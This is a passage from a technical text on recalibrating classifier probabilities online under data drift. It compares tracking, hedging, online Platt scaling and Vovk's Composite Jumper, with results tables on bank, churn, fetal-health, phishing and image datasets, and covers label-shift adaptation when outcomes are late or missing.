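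Tracking has no calibration guarantee, because an opponent who knows each forecast in advance can defeat any fixed rule. The opponent makes the outcome happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or lower and prevents it otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least half. The other version, called hedging, sometimes chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, and the opponent knows only the chances. With ten bands, its expected calibration error after T cases is at most

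0.05 + 20/√T

This is 0.33 for 5,000 cases and 0.07 for a million. It needs no assumption about drift but is loose for streams of ordinary length.

Gupta and Ramdas also ran the hedging method without inputs on five years of hourly rain records from Pittsburgh. After about 2,000 forecasts, it always predicted 35%, close to the overall frequency of about 37%. Sorting cases by a model's predictions first keeps the forecasts informative.

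Both versions use averages over the whole stream, which can hide current errors. Suppose the outcome rate in one band is 10% in the first half of a stream and 30% in the second. At the end, tracking forecasts 20% for cases in that band, 10 points too low. Over the whole stream, the mean forecast is 13% and the mean outcome is 20%, so the calibration error is only 7 points.

### Betting against the model

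Vovk's group applied a running adjustment called the Composite Jumper to the Bank Marketing calls. It uses a fixed set of candidate lines instead of fitting one. For two classes there are nine candidates, one for each combination of an intercept of −1, 0 or 1 and a slope of 0.5, 1 or 2. The Composite Jumper's forecast is a weighted average of the candidates' predictions and the model's own.

After each outcome, the method multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the model predicts an event with probability 0.10 and the candidate with intercept 1 and slope 1 predicts it with probability 0.23. The candidate's weight relative to the model's is then multiplied by 2.3 if the event occurs and by 0.85 if it doesn't.

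Over a long stable period this would leave all but one candidate with almost no weight, and the method would adapt very slowly when the population changed. The method therefore takes a small share J of the candidates' combined weight before each forecast and spreads it equally over all nine. With J = 0.001, no candidate's share can fall below about 0.0001. If the true rate for predictions of 0.10 rises to 0.33, the better candidate gains 0.17 nats per case on average, so it needs about 53 cases to catch up from the lowest possible share. Since nobody knows the best J in advance, the method runs three versions in parallel, with J = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

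Vovk and colleagues derive this from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets on each outcome at the odds the model's probabilities imply. If the model predicts p and the gambler bets according to a forecast q, the capital grows by a factor of q/p when the outcome occurs and (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. If p is the true probability, the average factor is 1, so no strategy can expect a profit. The logarithm of the final capital equals the model's total log-loss minus the gambler's.

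On the Bank Marketing calls, the capital reached about 10^3,232. This is overwhelming evidence that the forest's probabilities were wrong, but it doesn't show when they became wrong, because a gambler can also profit by betting against a model that was overconfident from the start.

The method gives the unadjusted model a permanent starting weight, π (here a weight, not an outcome rate). The probability that the combined forecasts give to the whole sequence of outcomes is therefore always at least π times the probability that the model gives to it. Taking logarithms, the total log-loss can exceed the model's by at most

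ln(1/π)

With π = 0.5, this is 0.69 nats for the entire stream, or 0.00002 nats per case over the 35,211 test calls. The adjustment therefore adds almost nothing to the log-loss, even if the model didn't need it.

Vovk's group also compare the method with a forecaster who knows in advance which candidate is best at each moment. Each change of candidate adds about ln 8 + ln(1/J) nats to the method's loss relative to that forecaster. With J = 0.0001 and as many forecasts as there are calls, the total for five changes would be about 62 nats, or 0.002 per call.

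These guarantees apply to log-loss, not ECE, and the candidates limit how far the method can correct a prediction. By the end of the label-shift simulation, the right correction turns a prediction of 0.5 into 0.007. None of the nine candidates reduces 0.5 below 0.27, so their average can't either. Online Platt scaling isn't restricted to such a narrow range of corrections.

Petej applied the method to the artificial datasets and rotated digits described earlier. Each ECE in the next table is an average over five models and four class counts.

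| Change to half of the test cases | Without adjustment | With adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Restricted inputs | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| One class removed | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Labels swapped | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.051 |

Petej notes that the improvement on unaltered data comes from errors in the models themselves. These errors presumably also account for much of the reduction in the next two rows, which is only 0.010 and 0.007 larger than on unaltered data. Testing the adjustment only on shifted data would have made the whole reduction appear to come from correcting for the shift.

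For digits rotated by 90 degrees, the adjustment lowered log-loss from 1.52 to 1.07 nats, which removed about a third of the increase since 10 degrees. Most of the increase remained because the network lacked the information to recognise a digit lying on its side. At 30 degrees, the adjustment reduced ECE from 0.024 to 0.018 but left log-loss at 0.28 nats.

### Comparing corrections on sorted records

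Gupta and Ramdas created drift in four real datasets by sorting the records in each by one variable and adding some noise to the order. They sorted 12,000 records from a bank's marketing campaign by age, credit records by sex, records of departing customers ("churn") by location, and records of fetal health by a measurement called acceleration. The model learns from one end of the sorted list and then predicts the rest. If the sorting variable is one of the model's inputs, the drift is pure covariate shift, because sorting doesn't change c(x).

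Petej repeated these experiments in 2025 with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The fixed version of Platt scaling fits a and b once, to the first 1,000 cases after the training data (300 for the fetal records). The windowed version refits them after every 500 cases (100 for the fetal records), using all the outcomes so far. The table gives the average calibration error over the three models and two datasets.

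| Correction | Bank and credit | Churn and fetal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Fixed Platt scaling | 0.036 | 0.085 |
| Windowed Platt scaling | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Online Platt scaling with tracking | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Composite Jumper | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging, then Composite Jumper | 0.009 | 0.018 |

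Comparing the fixed and online corrections helps show when the error arose. A fixed correction can repair only errors already present in the early cases. On the bank and credit data, it achieved 70% of the improvement that online Platt scaling did, so most of the repairable error was there almost from the start. On the churn and fetal data it achieved only 15%, so most of the error must have appeared as the inputs moved. Noise in the fixed correction can't explain the 15% figure. On the fetal data alone, the average error was 0.143 without correction, 0.127 with the fixed correction and 0.038 with the online one, and fitting two parameters to 300 cases wouldn't add nearly enough noise to cause that difference.

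Gupta and Ramdas also put the same records in random order, which removes the drift. The unadjusted model and the three kinds of Platt scaling then had more similar calibration errors. The churn and fetal results are therefore good evidence that a change in inputs alone can miscalibrate a model on real records. The change the researchers chose was unusually severe, though, since few banks train a model only on their youngest customers.

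The Composite Jumper did worse than online Platt scaling when applied directly to the models, perhaps because its nine candidates were too coarse or too close to the original predictions. When applied after hedging, it gave the lowest errors. But the noise floor for 10,000 forecasts in ten bands is about 0.01, so the small differences among the best methods mean little. The error measure also favors tracking, because it pools the whole stream and tracking sets each forecast to the average outcome so far.

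### Models that already learn online

Petej also applied the Composite Jumper to eight models that learn from each new case. The table gives log-loss in nats, averaged over five runs, on a two-class phishing dataset and a dataset with several types of image. The model names are Petej's abbreviations. ARF and SRP are designed to handle drift.

| Model | Phishing | Phishing, adjusted | Images | Images, adjusted |
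|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.234 | 0.190 | 0.432 | 0.430 |
| ARF | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.460 | 0.432 |
| Bagging | 0.229 | 0.184 | 0.437 | 0.431 |
| DriftARF | 0.224 | 0.203 | 0.455 | 0.431 |
| DriftSRP | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.439 | 0.431 |
| EFTree | 0.362 | 0.352 | 2.649 | 2.257 |
| Hoeffding | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| SRP | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.439 | 0.431 |
| Average | 0.260 | 0.238 | 0.718 | 0.659 |

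Log-loss fell in all 16 comparisons, but often by very little. On the image data, EFTree accounts for 84% of the total reduction. Without it, average log-loss falls only from 0.442 to 0.431.

For ARF on the phishing data, the advantage from online recalibration grew at a fairly constant rate over the stream. This suggests that the model was miscalibrated throughout, since a model that lost its calibration through drift would have benefited mostly after the change. A model that keeps learning can evidently still be miscalibrated, and a gain from recalibration doesn't prove that drift occurred.

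### When outcomes are late or missing

In all of these online experiments, the method received every outcome before it made the next forecast. When Vovk's group gave it only every hundredth outcome on the Bank Marketing calls, the benefit shrank. At that rate, collecting the 53 outcomes from the earlier calculation would take 5,300 calls, about as many as remained after the success rate began to rise steeply.

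On the electricity data, where records are half an hour apart, using outcomes from every hundredth record (about every two days) improved AUC only marginally, while using every tenth (every five hours) improved it substantially. The patterns that the adjustment used must therefore have changed within a day or two. This supports the suspicion that the adjustment benefited more from short runs of rising or falling prices than from a lasting change in the market. Giving the forest the most recent outcomes as additional inputs also reduced its errors, which suggests that the frozen model erred partly because it lacked information about the recent past.

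Delay causes a different problem from sparse outcomes. A correction for last month's error can have the wrong sign this month, as it did for some of the Avazu advertisements, and a faster update rule doesn't help.

Under label shift, unlabelled inputs can replace some of the missing outcomes. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues) uses them to recalibrate a model without target labels. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to streaming data. It uses a separate, calibrated classifier to estimate the current class frequencies from unlabelled cases, and keeps adjusting the original model to match them.

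The remaining error has one part that vanishes over time and another that depends on how well calibrated the separate classifier is. More data can't remove the second part. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and half of the patients in the source data are sick. The right predictions are then 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one, but an overconfident classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1. These outputs imply that 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones test positive. If the true share of sick patients falls to 20%, 32% of tests are positive, which under the classifier's implied rates corresponds to 27.5% of patients being sick. As more unlabelled patients arrive, the estimate converges to 27.5% instead of 20%.

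Calibrating the separate classifier more finely reduces this bias but leaves fewer labelled source cases for each level of prediction, which makes the calibration noisier. Jeong's group propose a way to balance the bias against the noise. The approach still depends on the assumption of label shift, which was wrong for the bank with the growing share of freelancers.
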